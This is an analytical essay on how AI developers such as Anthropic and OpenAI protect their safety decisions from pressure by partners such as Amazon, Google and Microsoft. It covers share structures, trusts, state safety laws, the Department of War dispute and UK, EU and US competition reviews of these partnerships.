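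The claim about larger safety teams has only indirect support. In the study of White House commitments, Google met 76.7% of the measures, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each, compared with 36.7% for both Inflection and Scale. Researchers who moved from Inflection to Microsoft joined a company that had published evidence of twice as many safety practices. But the scores reflect what companies disclosed, and large companies have more people to write disclosures. The scores don't measure the size of safety teams or how well companies tested their models.

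Inflection got credit for empowering its trust and safety teams, the measure closest to the defenders' argument, and Microsoft didn't. A tester who joins a bigger team may get more chips and colleagues but lose the authority to stop a launch. Whether the move makes releases safer depends on how often the tester would have needed that authority and how many faults the extra resources help to find.

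## Checking the start-up's defences against pressure

Inflection's safety team could delay a launch only while Inflection still employed it. A start-up that wants its safety rules to survive pressure from a powerful partner needs protections that the partner can't vote away, buy out or hire away. Anthropic's structure, which it revised for its November 2026 share offering, combines most of the known protections. Each deals with a particular kind of pressure, so a share class that stops Amazon from voting out a director, for example, doesn't help if chips are delivered late.

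### Shares without votes

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share | No |
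| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which give them no vote in ordinary shareholder decisions. Neither can help elect a director who favours quicker launches or back a resolution against an expensive safety measure. A partner with ordinary shares could do both, and could win the vote without holding a majority itself if enough other investors agreed.

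Holders of non-voting shares can still vote in one narrow case. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the holders of a share class can vote on charter changes that would harm the rights of that class. Asianet Newsable reported that Amazon was due to own 33.9% of Class N and Google 31.6%. Together they could block such a change, but this would protect the terms of their own shares, which a safety plan would rarely need to alter.

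Partners can also sell. Class N shares generally become Class A shares, with votes, when an unaffiliated buyer gets them. The figures in Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic* give Amazon 1.92 billion shares and imply that there are about 7.4 billion Class A shares. If Amazon sold everything to outside investors, the buyers would have

1.92 ÷ (7.4 + 1.92) × 49.9% ≈ 10%

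of the general vote. That isn't enough to outvote the founders, but a sale that large would push down the share price, and even a credible hint of one might. Anthropic's employees hold shares too, so its managers would care. Amazon would lose money on whatever it hadn't yet sold, which makes this a costly threat to carry out.

### Caps on what a partner can own

Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports ownership caps of 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google. Amazon's cap seems to conflict with the 14.7% of Anthropic it was due to own after the offering. Clubic, citing Bloomberg, describes the 12% as a limit on converting Amazon's notes into shares. That limit may be based on a broader count that includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares would be 12% of 16 billion. A count of 16 billion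 is possible, since about 13 billion shares were due to exist after the offering and the fully diluted valuation that Clubic gives implies about 18 billion, but the published accounts don't confirm that the cap is calculated this way.

A cap on non-voting shares does little to protect a start-up from an investor's pressure, because it doesn't limit cloud contracts, sales fees or loans. Amazon also keeps the notes it hasn't converted into shares, so it still gains if Anthropic's value rises.

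Amazon chose not to waive its cap, which implies that it could have. A start-up can't rely much on a limit that its partner can lift. The cap may exist for Amazon's benefit, perhaps to avoid rules that apply to larger holdings. Clubic reports that Amazon has promised to keep the cap, which helps if the promise binds Amazon for long enough.

### The founders' half of the votes

The co-founders' company, Founder LLC, casts its 50.1% of the votes as a block. A majority of its seven members decides how to cast them, so any four can settle a general shareholder vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

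This voting structure is a strong defence against a takeover. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the structure could obstruct an unwanted merger, a tender offer (an offer to buy shares directly from their holders) or an attempt to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Founders usually lose control gradually as they sell shares to pay for growth, but the share of the vote held by Anthropic's founders stays the same when the company issues more stock, so they can take another $20 billion from a partner without losing voting power.

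However, a partner that wants a faster release doesn't need to win a shareholder vote if it can persuade the founders, who run the company and know its costs. They have pledged 80% of their personal holdings to charity, which reduces their stake in the share price, but the remaining 20% is still worth a great deal. Their votes protect their freedom to decide, but they could use that freedom to release sooner. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026 without any shareholder forcing it to, and attributed the decision to competition.

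The founders' control can also end. If Founder LLC has fewer than three members for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that founders can lose their membership for reasons that include leaving Anthropic or selling too many shares.

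So a partner that hired five of the seven founders could start the process, unless successors took their places. The founders' votes would disappear 540 days later. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so hostile shareholders would take longer to replace the directors shareholders elect.

### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

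Amazon and Google choose none of Anthropic's seven directors. The trust elects four, and Class A and Class F shareholders elect the other three, so in practice the founders choose those three.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, so they wouldn't gain financially if a partner released its next payment.

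The trust can act only by choosing directors. It has no direct power to dismiss Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and its published powers don't include stopping a launch. If Anthropic's managers cut a test short to please Google, the trustees would have to find out and then either persuade their directors to intervene or replace those directors, and the model might be on sale by then.

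Directors therefore need information as much as votes. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman in 2022, but two of them learned about ChatGPT's launch from social media. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. How much the committee protects Anthropic from pressure depends on whether testers can reach it before a launch and whether its members can judge what they hear. Zvi thought the trust looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

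Zvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. That is one reason employees have Class E shares. He explains that how many votes employees get depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity, which favours people who have already given up some of their gains.

A repeat of November 2023 would therefore look different at Anthropic. OpenAI's staff helped to reverse their board's decision by threatening to move to Microsoft. If Anthropic's trust turned against the company's founders, the founders and staff could respond with an effective vote without needing a job offer from Amazon, so Amazon would have less influence over the outcome than Microsoft may have had. But the trust couldn't hold out against united founders and employees any better than OpenAI's old board did.

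### Is the trust too weak, or weak enough?

Before the share offering, critics worried more about investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, said that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. It argued that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

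The same blog, AI Lab Watch, later obtained the company's charter. It concluded in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that most of the stockholders' power over the trust probably came from a separate, unpublished Trust Agreement. The charter itself looked more protective. The blog read it to mean that the trust's special shares would last for ever unless the trust itself chose to convert them, but admitted that this reading "seems crazy".

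The trust's designers had defended the override as a safeguard for an experiment. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explained that changing the trust without its consent would take a supermajority of stockholders, and that the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Stockholders could therefore correct an early mistake fairly easily, but the trust would be harder to remove later.

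Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, answered the worry about partners in Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. He said Amazon and Google had no voting shares, so they wouldn't count towards the supermajority. That is a good reply about those two companies, but it doesn't help if other investors want the same thing they do.

*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes an argument by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, who defend the trust because it is weak. Their argument starts with Unilever's purchase of Ben & Jerry's in 2000, when Unilever agreed to let an independent board overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board refused to renew the licence of the brand's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value.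 Unilever then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the board had wanted to prevent.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's dismissal, where guardians with too much power provoked a reaction that defeated their aims. Anthropic's investors could remove the trust, so Fried expects its trustees to back off before a dispute gets that far. The trustees can push the company in a direction, he told Gioino, "but they can't go too far".

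Fried and the critics therefore agree about how the trust would behave under heavy pressure, but disagree about whether that is good. Fried's evidence is thin, because only three companies have tried such a structure, and a dispute over ice cream sales is a poor guide to one over a dangerous model. His argument also implies that the trust would retreat when investors objected strongly. Such a trust might get a tester another week, but it would give way when safety cost investors the most, which is when Anthropic would need it.

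The public prospectus, which came out nearly five months after Gioino's article, changes who can use this weakness. If Zvi's reading is right, a trustee who wants to delay a model now has to worry mainly about the founders and employees. Public investors can't outvote the founders on general matters, and Amazon and Google can't vote on those matters. This makes the trust a poor check on Anthropic's leaders, but it doesn't let the partners use the weakness to influence the company.

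### OpenAI's structure after October 2025

OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the commercial company. Microsoft owns about 27% of that company, but its stake doesn't let it elect any directors. Anthropic's trust elects only a majority of Anthropic's directors.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also veto safety-related decisions. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, made this a condition of letting OpenAI restructure. The committee can require safeguards and stop a model's release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's.

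If Microsoft wanted OpenAI to launch in March and OpenAI's committee wanted to wait until May, the committee could refuse. Microsoft couldn't remove the committee through a private deal with Altman, because OpenAI has made commitments about it to two public officials. Nothing in the published description of Anthropic's trust bears on a release decision as directly as the committee's power to refuse.

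Almost every director of the OpenAI Foundation also sits on the company's board, so mostly the same people supervise safety and the business. Gioino reports Fried's view that Altman picked the current board. Its members may be reluctant to veto a launch against his wishes, whoever is pressing for it. Fried himself has the opposite worry, that future directors could do great damage because investors cannot remove them. He thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the terms if its structure made a share offering difficult.

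The veto also covers only what OpenAI releases. The published terms don't establish whether the committee could stop Microsoft from using a model it already has under its licence, and they don't prevent Microsoft from again offering jobs to OpenAI's staff. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both founded AI companies after the 2023 crisis, but neither set up a comparable oversight body.

### Permission to put safety ahead of profit

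Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

This helps protect directors if investors sue over lost sales. Suppose Anthropic delays a model for two months and an investor sues, arguing that the board gave up $5 billion in sales for no good reason. The directors can reply that the law required them to consider the public as well. Anthropic has warned investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for this reason. It says it already chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computers for research and safety.

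The duty doesn't tell directors how to balance these interests, though, so a board that rushed a launch could also claim to have balanced them. Delaware also lets only shareholders with large enough holdings sue to enforce the duty. Amazon and Google would qualify, but a hospital attacked using a misused model would not. Public benefit status therefore allows a board to resist a partner but doesn't require it to.

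It can't supply chips either. Anthropic relies on having several cloud providers and a lot of cash for that. It may be depending less on its partners for sales. Clubic put the share of Anthropic's revenue that came through their clouds at about 44% for the first three quarters of 2026, compared with 48% for the first half. Having several suppliers helps little if they all want the same thing, or if a government order affects them all.

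### When the law enforces a safety framework

A start-up can also resist a partner by pointing out that what it wants is illegal. Since January 2026 California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a developer must also:

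- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger;
- publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with its reasons;
- refrain from retaliating against employees who report serious dangers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, which is also California's limit for each violation. Neither law sets a minimum testing period or requires a state official to approve a model before release.

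Suppose Tern, the invented start-up, has published a framework that promises eight weeks of tests for any model that is good at breaking into networks. Holloway's executive calls to ask for a March launch. Without the law, Tern's chief executive could agree on the phone and nobody else would need to know. With it, Tern would have to finish the tests, break the law, or publish a weaker framework and explain why. It would be embarrassing to admit publicly that the reason was a hall its cloud provider had booked. One of Tern's testers could also report the call to the state, and that risk might deter Holloway's executive from making it.

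The law helps Tern even if Holloway is certain to be angry. Tern's chief executive has less need to justify refusing to shorten the tests when the law forbids it, and Holloway gains little by threatening to withhold chips.

But developers write their own frameworks, and a legal duty to follow them gives developers a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has accused Anthropic of doing this. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin complains that the company supplemented its main safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding provisions on models it uses internally. If Calvin is right, a partner could ask for early internal access to a model without asking Anthropic to break that framework.

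The fines are also small. Anthropic takes in $1 million roughly every eight minutes, based on its third-quarter revenue of about $16.8 billion. The publicity, or a judge's order, would probably worry it more. These duties fall on the company that develops the model. If a partner has a licence to release that model in its own product, the start-up's framework may not bind the partner, so a law like SB 53 might not have prevented a case like Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India.

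### The dispute with the Department of War

In 2026 the US government put more public pressure on Anthropic than any partner had. The Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, used Claude under a contract worth up to $200 million. The department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let it use the model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

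In late February Amodei rejected a final demand to drop the two limits. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who leads the department, declared the company a supply-chain risk and announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all military contractors, so Hegseth's announcement, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from its three main clouds at once, however carefully it had spread its work among them. The formal designation was narrower, and all three companies told customers they could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department.

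Microsoft went further and filed a brief in Anthropic's lawsuit in March, asking the court to suspend the designation temporarily. It had its own reasons, since it used Claude in its products and might have had to rework what it supplied to the military. More than 30 Google and OpenAI employees also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but they did so in a personal capacity, so it isn't evidence of what Google wanted.

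Reuters reported in early March that some investors were privately pushing Anthropic to de-escalate the dispute, and that Amodei had discussed it with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. This is evidence that investors tried to influence how Anthropic handled the dispute, but not that Jassy asked Amodei to give up either limit. Jassy may have wanted a compromise, or only to know what would happen to Amazon's own contracts.

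In February, Anthropic kept the limits instead of giving them up to end the dispute, and it sued in March. On 27 August, a federal court in Northern California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an analysis based on filings, court records and company statements.

Some investors pressured Anthropic, at least one partner publicly supported it, and it kept its limits past the deadline. Anthropic's structure may have helped. Investors who thought Amodei was being stubborn had no realistic way to vote him out, and Amazon and Google had no votes at all. But he may not have needed that protection. The contract's full value was only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and giving in might have driven away employees and customers. Amodei later cited the dispute as one of several decisions that had been expensive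 for Anthropic, and Zvi agreed that their cost was substantial.

Anthropic's defences would have faced a much harder test if the courts had upheld Hegseth's announcement in its broadest form. Amazon would have had to choose between its military contracts and Anthropic, one of its largest customers. Anthropic could have kept both limits and every founder's vote and still lost the computers it needed to run Claude.

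### A checklist of defences and gaps

An outsider can use this table to check another start-up's defences. "Open" marks a kind of pressure that Anthropic's share structure and the two state laws largely do not address.

| Source of pressure | Defence that meets it | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A partner votes for directors who want faster releases | Non-voting shares, the founders' 50.1% and the trust's four seats | The founders' votes can expire, and shares gain votes when a partner sells them |
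| A partner tries to take over the company | The founders' 50.1% | The founders may agree to sell |
| An investor sues over a costly delay | Public benefit status | It permits caution but doesn't require it |
| A partner asks the start-up to skip a published test | SB 53 and, from 2027, the RAISE Act | The start-up can weaken its framework, and fines are small |
| One supplier threatens to withhold chips | Several suppliers and large cash reserves | Replacing a whole supplier is slow and expensive |
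| A government order or shortage affects every supplier | **Open** | A lawsuit may succeed, but perhaps too late |
| A partner pushes a rival's model to cloud customers | Direct sales and several clouds | Many businesses prefer to buy through their existing cloud |
| A partner ties its next payment to revenue | **Open**, except for a start-up with enough cash to forgo the payment | A young start-up may have no alternative |
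| A partner hires the founders or safety staff | **Open** | Losing enough founders can also end their voting control |
| A partner releases a licensed model itself | **Open**, unless the licence requires the start-up's approval | The start-up's own delay doesn't keep the model from the public |
| A partner persuades the founders in private | The trust, if its directors find out in time | The founders and employees can together overrule the trust |

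## What competition authorities have found, and what their tests leave out

Journalists and investors have to rely on leaks and filings to understand a partnership, but a competition authority can order both companies to hand over their contracts and emails. Between May 2024 and March 2025, the UK's competition authority, the CMA, decided five cases about AI start-ups and their partners. These decisions are the closest public equivalent to an official ruling on influence without ownership. But merger law exists to protect competition, so the CMA asked whether a partner could steer a start-up's business, not whether it had changed a safety test.

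### How much influence the law requires

UK merger law recognises three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest, which usually means most of the votes. The second is de facto control, the ability to determine a company's policy without a controlling interest. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect that policy, for example by vetoing proposals. "Policy" means how the company behaves in its market, including its strategy and commercial aims. The law firm Willkie's briefing *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026) says that a stake of 25% or more generally confers material influence, and that a smaller stake can too if combined with, for example, a board seat.

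The CMA can also find material influence in a loan or a supply contract if the start-up depends on it. Under its guidance, it can consider whether a company would avoid a strategy because it expected a conflict with the investor. Tern's finance director was in that position even though Holloway had threatened nothing, so the CMA can, at least in principle, take account of unspoken pressure under UK law.

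The European Commission can review a deal as a merger only if it gives the buyer lasting "decisive influence" over a company, typically through power over its budget, business plan or senior appointments. This is a higher bar than material influence. Germany also has a test with a lower bar than the Commission's, "competitively significant influence".

US law doesn't set out such levels of control. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a company from buying all or part of another's shares or assets if doing so may substantially lessen competition. Buying a minority stake can therefore break the law even if it gives the buyer no control, though shares bought purely as an investment are exempt. Finding out about the deal is the harder problem. Companies must report large purchases of voting shares and assets in advance, but not purchases of non-voting shares like those Amazon and Google hold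 in Anthropic. They don't usually have to report non-exclusive licences or job offers either.

Section 8 of the same act bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions where they compete only slightly. It is meant to stop rivals from coordinating. The ban applies in the same way whether a shared director urges a start-up to hurry its tests or to be cautious.

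### The Mistral, Inflection and Anthropic decisions

The CMA can review a completed deal only if

I and (T or S) and D.

I means that the buyer has gained one of the three levels of control, or moved up a level. T means that the target's UK turnover is above the threshold, which was £70 million in 2024. S means that the two companies together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK, and that the deal increases that share. D means that the CMA is within its deadline, normally four months after the deal became public. If any of the three parts fails, the CMA has no power to review the deal and does not have to decide the others.

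| Deal and date of decision | Enough influence? | Turnover or share test met? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral, May 2024 | No | Not decided | No power to review |
| Microsoft and Inflection, September 2024 | Yes | Yes, on share of supply | Reviewed and cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024 | Not decided | No | No power to review |
| Google and Anthropic, November 2024 | No | Turnover missed, share not decided | No power to review |
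| Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no step up to control | Not decided | No power to review |

Mistral, a French developer, was the easiest case. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), Microsoft had bought €15 million of bonds that would convert into less than 1% of the company. It supplied a modest part of Mistral's computing, and Mistral could sell its models on other clouds. To judge whether a computing contract would confer influence, the CMA looked for dependence, such as through a contract that locks a start-up into one supplier or restricts how it sells its own technology.

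In the Inflection case, Microsoft argued that it had only hired people who chose to resign, as any employer may. The CMA replied that a team and its know-how can count as a business if they allow the team's work to continue elsewhere. For the share test, the CMA measured UK visits to chatbot websites and counted ChatGPT's visits as Microsoft's, because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. The combined share exceeded 25%, though Inflection contributed at most five percentage points. Microsoft's influence over OpenAI therefore helped bring the Inflection deal under review. The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor.

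The CMA closed its Amazon case only because the deal fell below the size thresholds for review. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes Amazon's $4 billion investment in convertible notes, its role as primary cloud provider, and its right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA thought that such rights could in principle contribute to material influence. But Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million, and the two companies' share of supply was below 25% on every measure. The decision therefore doesn't show that Anthropic was independent of Amazon.

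Google had similar consultation rights, and this time the CMA did assess their effect. It concluded in *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that the rights were unlikely to give Google material influence by themselves, partly because other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things. Anthropic had several sources of computing power and funding, and no term required it to get Google's consent for a course of action. The companies' internal documents showed a lot of contact, but most of it was technical, and the CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google on commercial policy.

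That finding is real evidence that Google didn't have much influence in 2024, because the CMA read documents that outsiders can't. But it covers a much smaller partnership than today's. Google's rights were in a side letter first signed in October 2022, and the CMA learned of them only in April 2024, through its Amazon inquiry.

Anthropic's turnover would probably no longer keep it outside the CMA's merger rules. The threshold has since risen to £100 million, but that is less than 1% of the company's revenue for the first half of 2026, so Anthropic would meet it if even 1% of that revenue came from British customers. To review a partnership, the CMA would still need a new deal that increased the partner's influence.

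### Had Microsoft's influence over OpenAI become control?

The CMA opened its OpenAI inquiry on 8 December 2023, three weeks after the board dismissed Altman, because Microsoft might have helped to bring him back. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, but the deadline for reviewing how it gained that influence had long passed. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explains that the authority could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

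The CMA looked first at money and governance. Microsoft's vetoes were mostly standard investor protections. Its 2019 and 2021 agreements had let it appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement removed that right. In practice, Microsoft had regular contact with OpenAI's managers, and the CMA saw instances where Microsoft used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over commercial policy.

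The CMA judged that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the November 2023 crisis. It thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff had also put pressure on the board. It judged Microsoft's part in choosing the new directors "not decisive". More than a year later, the trial of Musk's lawsuit made the executives' texts about candidates public, and nothing in them clearly contradicts the CMA's view.

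Supplying computing gave Microsoft more power. The CMA found that Microsoft's control of this supply had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies on other clouds. In January 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft gave up some of its exclusivity. It now had a right of first refusal on most new capacity, and OpenAI could build more with other suppliers, mainly for research and training. The CMA relied heavily on this change when it concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. The inquiry may have encouraged Microsoft to loosen the terms, though OpenAI's demand for computing was also growing quickly.

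Microsoft's licence and consent rights were the third source of influence. In the first half of 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the CMA removed the passage that might have explained why. The other company built its product on OpenAI's API alone. This is one of the few documented cases in which a partner's wishes may have changed what a start-up did. Microsoft was apparently content for OpenAI to make a deal with Apple.

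OpenAI changed its account during the inquiry. At first it told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in five "critical inputs", all redacted, and gave examples of Microsoft using its leverage. The second account fits the internal papers better. But OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft over computing and OpenAI's corporate structure, and may have hoped that a regulator's interest would help it in those talks.

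The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI and used it to try to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims. But Microsoft could not dictate those plans. OpenAI had found new investors, sold a business version of ChatGPT to Microsoft's customers and added features for Google Drive.

Critics quoted in TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* suggested that government pressure for economic growth had affected the outcome. Their suspicion is understandable, because the government had recently replaced the CMA's chair with a former Amazon executive, but the CMA based its stated reasons on changes to the partnership that did happen.

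Later that year Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI's restructured company. Under UK law, a stake above 25% generally counts as material influence, but Microsoft already had that influence, so the stake alone did not give the CMA a new reason to act.

### What the Commission and Germany concluded

Fortune (2024) reported in May that the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership would avoid a formal EU investigation because it fell short of a takeover. The Commission confirmed in June that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control, but it continued to examine whether the exclusivity terms harmed competitors. This is consistent with the CMA's finding, since a partner can have a great deal of material influence without decisive influence.

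Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, decided in November 2023 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI because OpenAI had no substantial operations in Germany when Microsoft first invested in 2019. The authority would look again if Microsoft's influence grew. None of the three authorities found that Microsoft lacked influence.

### What the tests leave out

A release date is part of how a company behaves in its market, so a partner's power over it could count as influence over policy. Safety testing is harder to fit into the definition. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide resources among research and training, safety work, and commercial products. That would be important evidence if true, but OpenAI said it to support its first account, in which Microsoft had no material influence. The CMA did not test the part about safety in its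 published reasoning.

Authorities also test for a general ability to affect policy, whereas a partner might change only one decision. Suppose Holloway had no material influence over Tern, but persuaded it in one phone call to drop a week of testing. An authority could correctly rule that Holloway lacked material influence, and the public would learn nothing from the ruling about the dropped testing.

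Redactions hide some terms that could directly affect model releases. In its description of the 2023 Microsoft-OpenAI agreement, the CMA wrote that neither company could make OpenAI's models [redacted]. The missing words may refer to the earlier limit on publishing model weights, which the October 2025 terms seem to have relaxed, but outsiders can't confirm this.

Competition and safety concerns can lead to opposite remedies. The CMA worried that Microsoft might deny rival cloud companies access to OpenAI's models. The obvious remedy is to sell the models through more cloud companies, but a safety reviewer might prefer fewer sellers, at least for a model that is good at breaking into networks.

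### Should authorities review more of these deals?

Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI is the best argument for wider review. The CMA didn't investigate it then because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. By the time ChatGPT had made OpenAI important, the deadline for a review had long passed. A test based on a deal's price rather than the start-up's sales would catch some investments earlier, including Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic. In the US, Congress could also require companies to report large non-voting stakes in advance, along with deals that combine a licence with hiring most of a start-up's team.

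Companies can choose a form of deal that authorities are less likely to see. Whether an authority can review a deal can also depend on local rules, as in the Inflection case. The Commission considered that deal a merger, but could no longer review it after an EU court ruling in September 2024 limited which cases member states could refer to it. The Bundeskartellamt also thought German merger law could cover such a deal, but it could not review this one because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

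Investors' lawyers answer that review is already too unpredictable. Cleary Gottlieb's *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation* argues that the CMA has stretched its tests to reach deals with minimal connection to the UK. An investor who can't tell whether a small stake will trigger an inquiry may demand better terms or decide not to invest.

Anthropic made a related argument in 2025, when the US Department of Justice wanted a court to make Google sell its AI investments in a case about its search monopoly. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would lower Anthropic's value and make it harder to raise money. The department dropped the demand that March and instead asked for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. Anthropic was protecting its own interests, and a forced sale is far more drastic than a review, but the department evidently took the risk to start-ups seriously.

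Blocking deals could also strengthen the largest companies. One company told the FTC that few developers could go beyond the best existing models, and that partnerships with cloud companies were an important way to stay ahead. Without that support, start-ups would have to compete with Google, which has its own chips, data centres and laboratory.

These are good reasons not to ban such deals or delay them for long. The OpenAI inquiry took 15 months, while Poolside had about six weeks to find money for its chips. But they are weaker reasons not to examine the deals at all, since companies don't have to notify the CMA before closing a deal, and Amazon had paid its full $4 billion before the CMA sent its first formal questions. Requiring partners to report large stakes and team hires, with any review coming later, would burden a start-up much less than making it wait for approval.

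### Where inquiries and reforms stand in late 2026

In January 2026 the UK government proposed narrowing the test for whether a buyer has material influence to a closed list of factors, to make the outcome easier to predict. The CMA welcomed the package of reforms as refinements and saw no need for more sweeping changes. A bill followed in May, but Travers Smith's *UK Competition Reform Not A Priority For Burnham* (2026) reported in November that the new prime minister's team appeared to have shelved it. The CMA can therefore still consider any source of influence, including the fear of annoying a partner.

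The CMA has become less eager to use its powers, however. Mondaq's *The Likely Implications For UK Competition Policy Of Andy Burnham's Premiership* reports that the authority reviews fewer mergers and has not opened the investigation of the largest cloud companies that its own earlier inquiry recommended. According to Mondaq's *Q4 2026* (2026), the responsible minister has no plans to change the government's instructions to the authority, which emphasise growth.

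In the US, the FTC's study of the three big partnerships ended in January 2025 with a staff report rather than a lawsuit. Staff listed six subjects for further work, including whether cloud companies might steer customers towards their own models and away from a partner's. None of the six concerned safety testing. The European Commission began revising its merger guidelines in 2025, but these cover how it judges a merger's effects, so new ones would not extend merger review to a partnership that gives neither company decisive influence over the other.

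### What a reviewer could already ask

Authorities can ask about releases under existing laws. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2024) required sworn answers about a partner's oversight rights and its influence on product launches. It also asked for documents on any restriction that a partner had placed on a start-up's decisions. But many of its document requests covered only material written by or for "senior management", a term that included the heads of pricing, marketing and security but did not mention a head of safety. A memo from a testing team to its own manager could therefore fall outside the order.

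In September 2025 the FTC used the same legal power to question companies about AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners. The FTC (2025) asked how they test and monitor for harm before and after a product's release. A single order could combine the two sets of questions and ask a start-up and its partner:

- What release dates did the start-up plan for each major model, who asked for changes, and what reasons did people record at the time?
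- When did the partner learn of test results or a possible delay, and had the start-up already decided what to do?
- Did anyone at the partner ask for a test or safeguard to be dropped, shortened or added, including by phone?
- Did the safety team get the computing power it requested, and if not, who refused?
- Which plans did the start-up abandon because it expected the partner to object?
- Could the partner release a model before the start-up had finished testing it, and did it ever do so?
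- After a licence-and-hire deal, who took over the start-up's safety commitments, and where did its testers go?

The CMA could justify asking most of these questions when it investigates whether a partner has material influence, because launches and the use of scarce computing power are part of a start-up's strategy. The answers could show whether a partner changed a decision. The CMA would also need the test results, and people qualified to interpret them, to find out whether the change made a release more dangerous.
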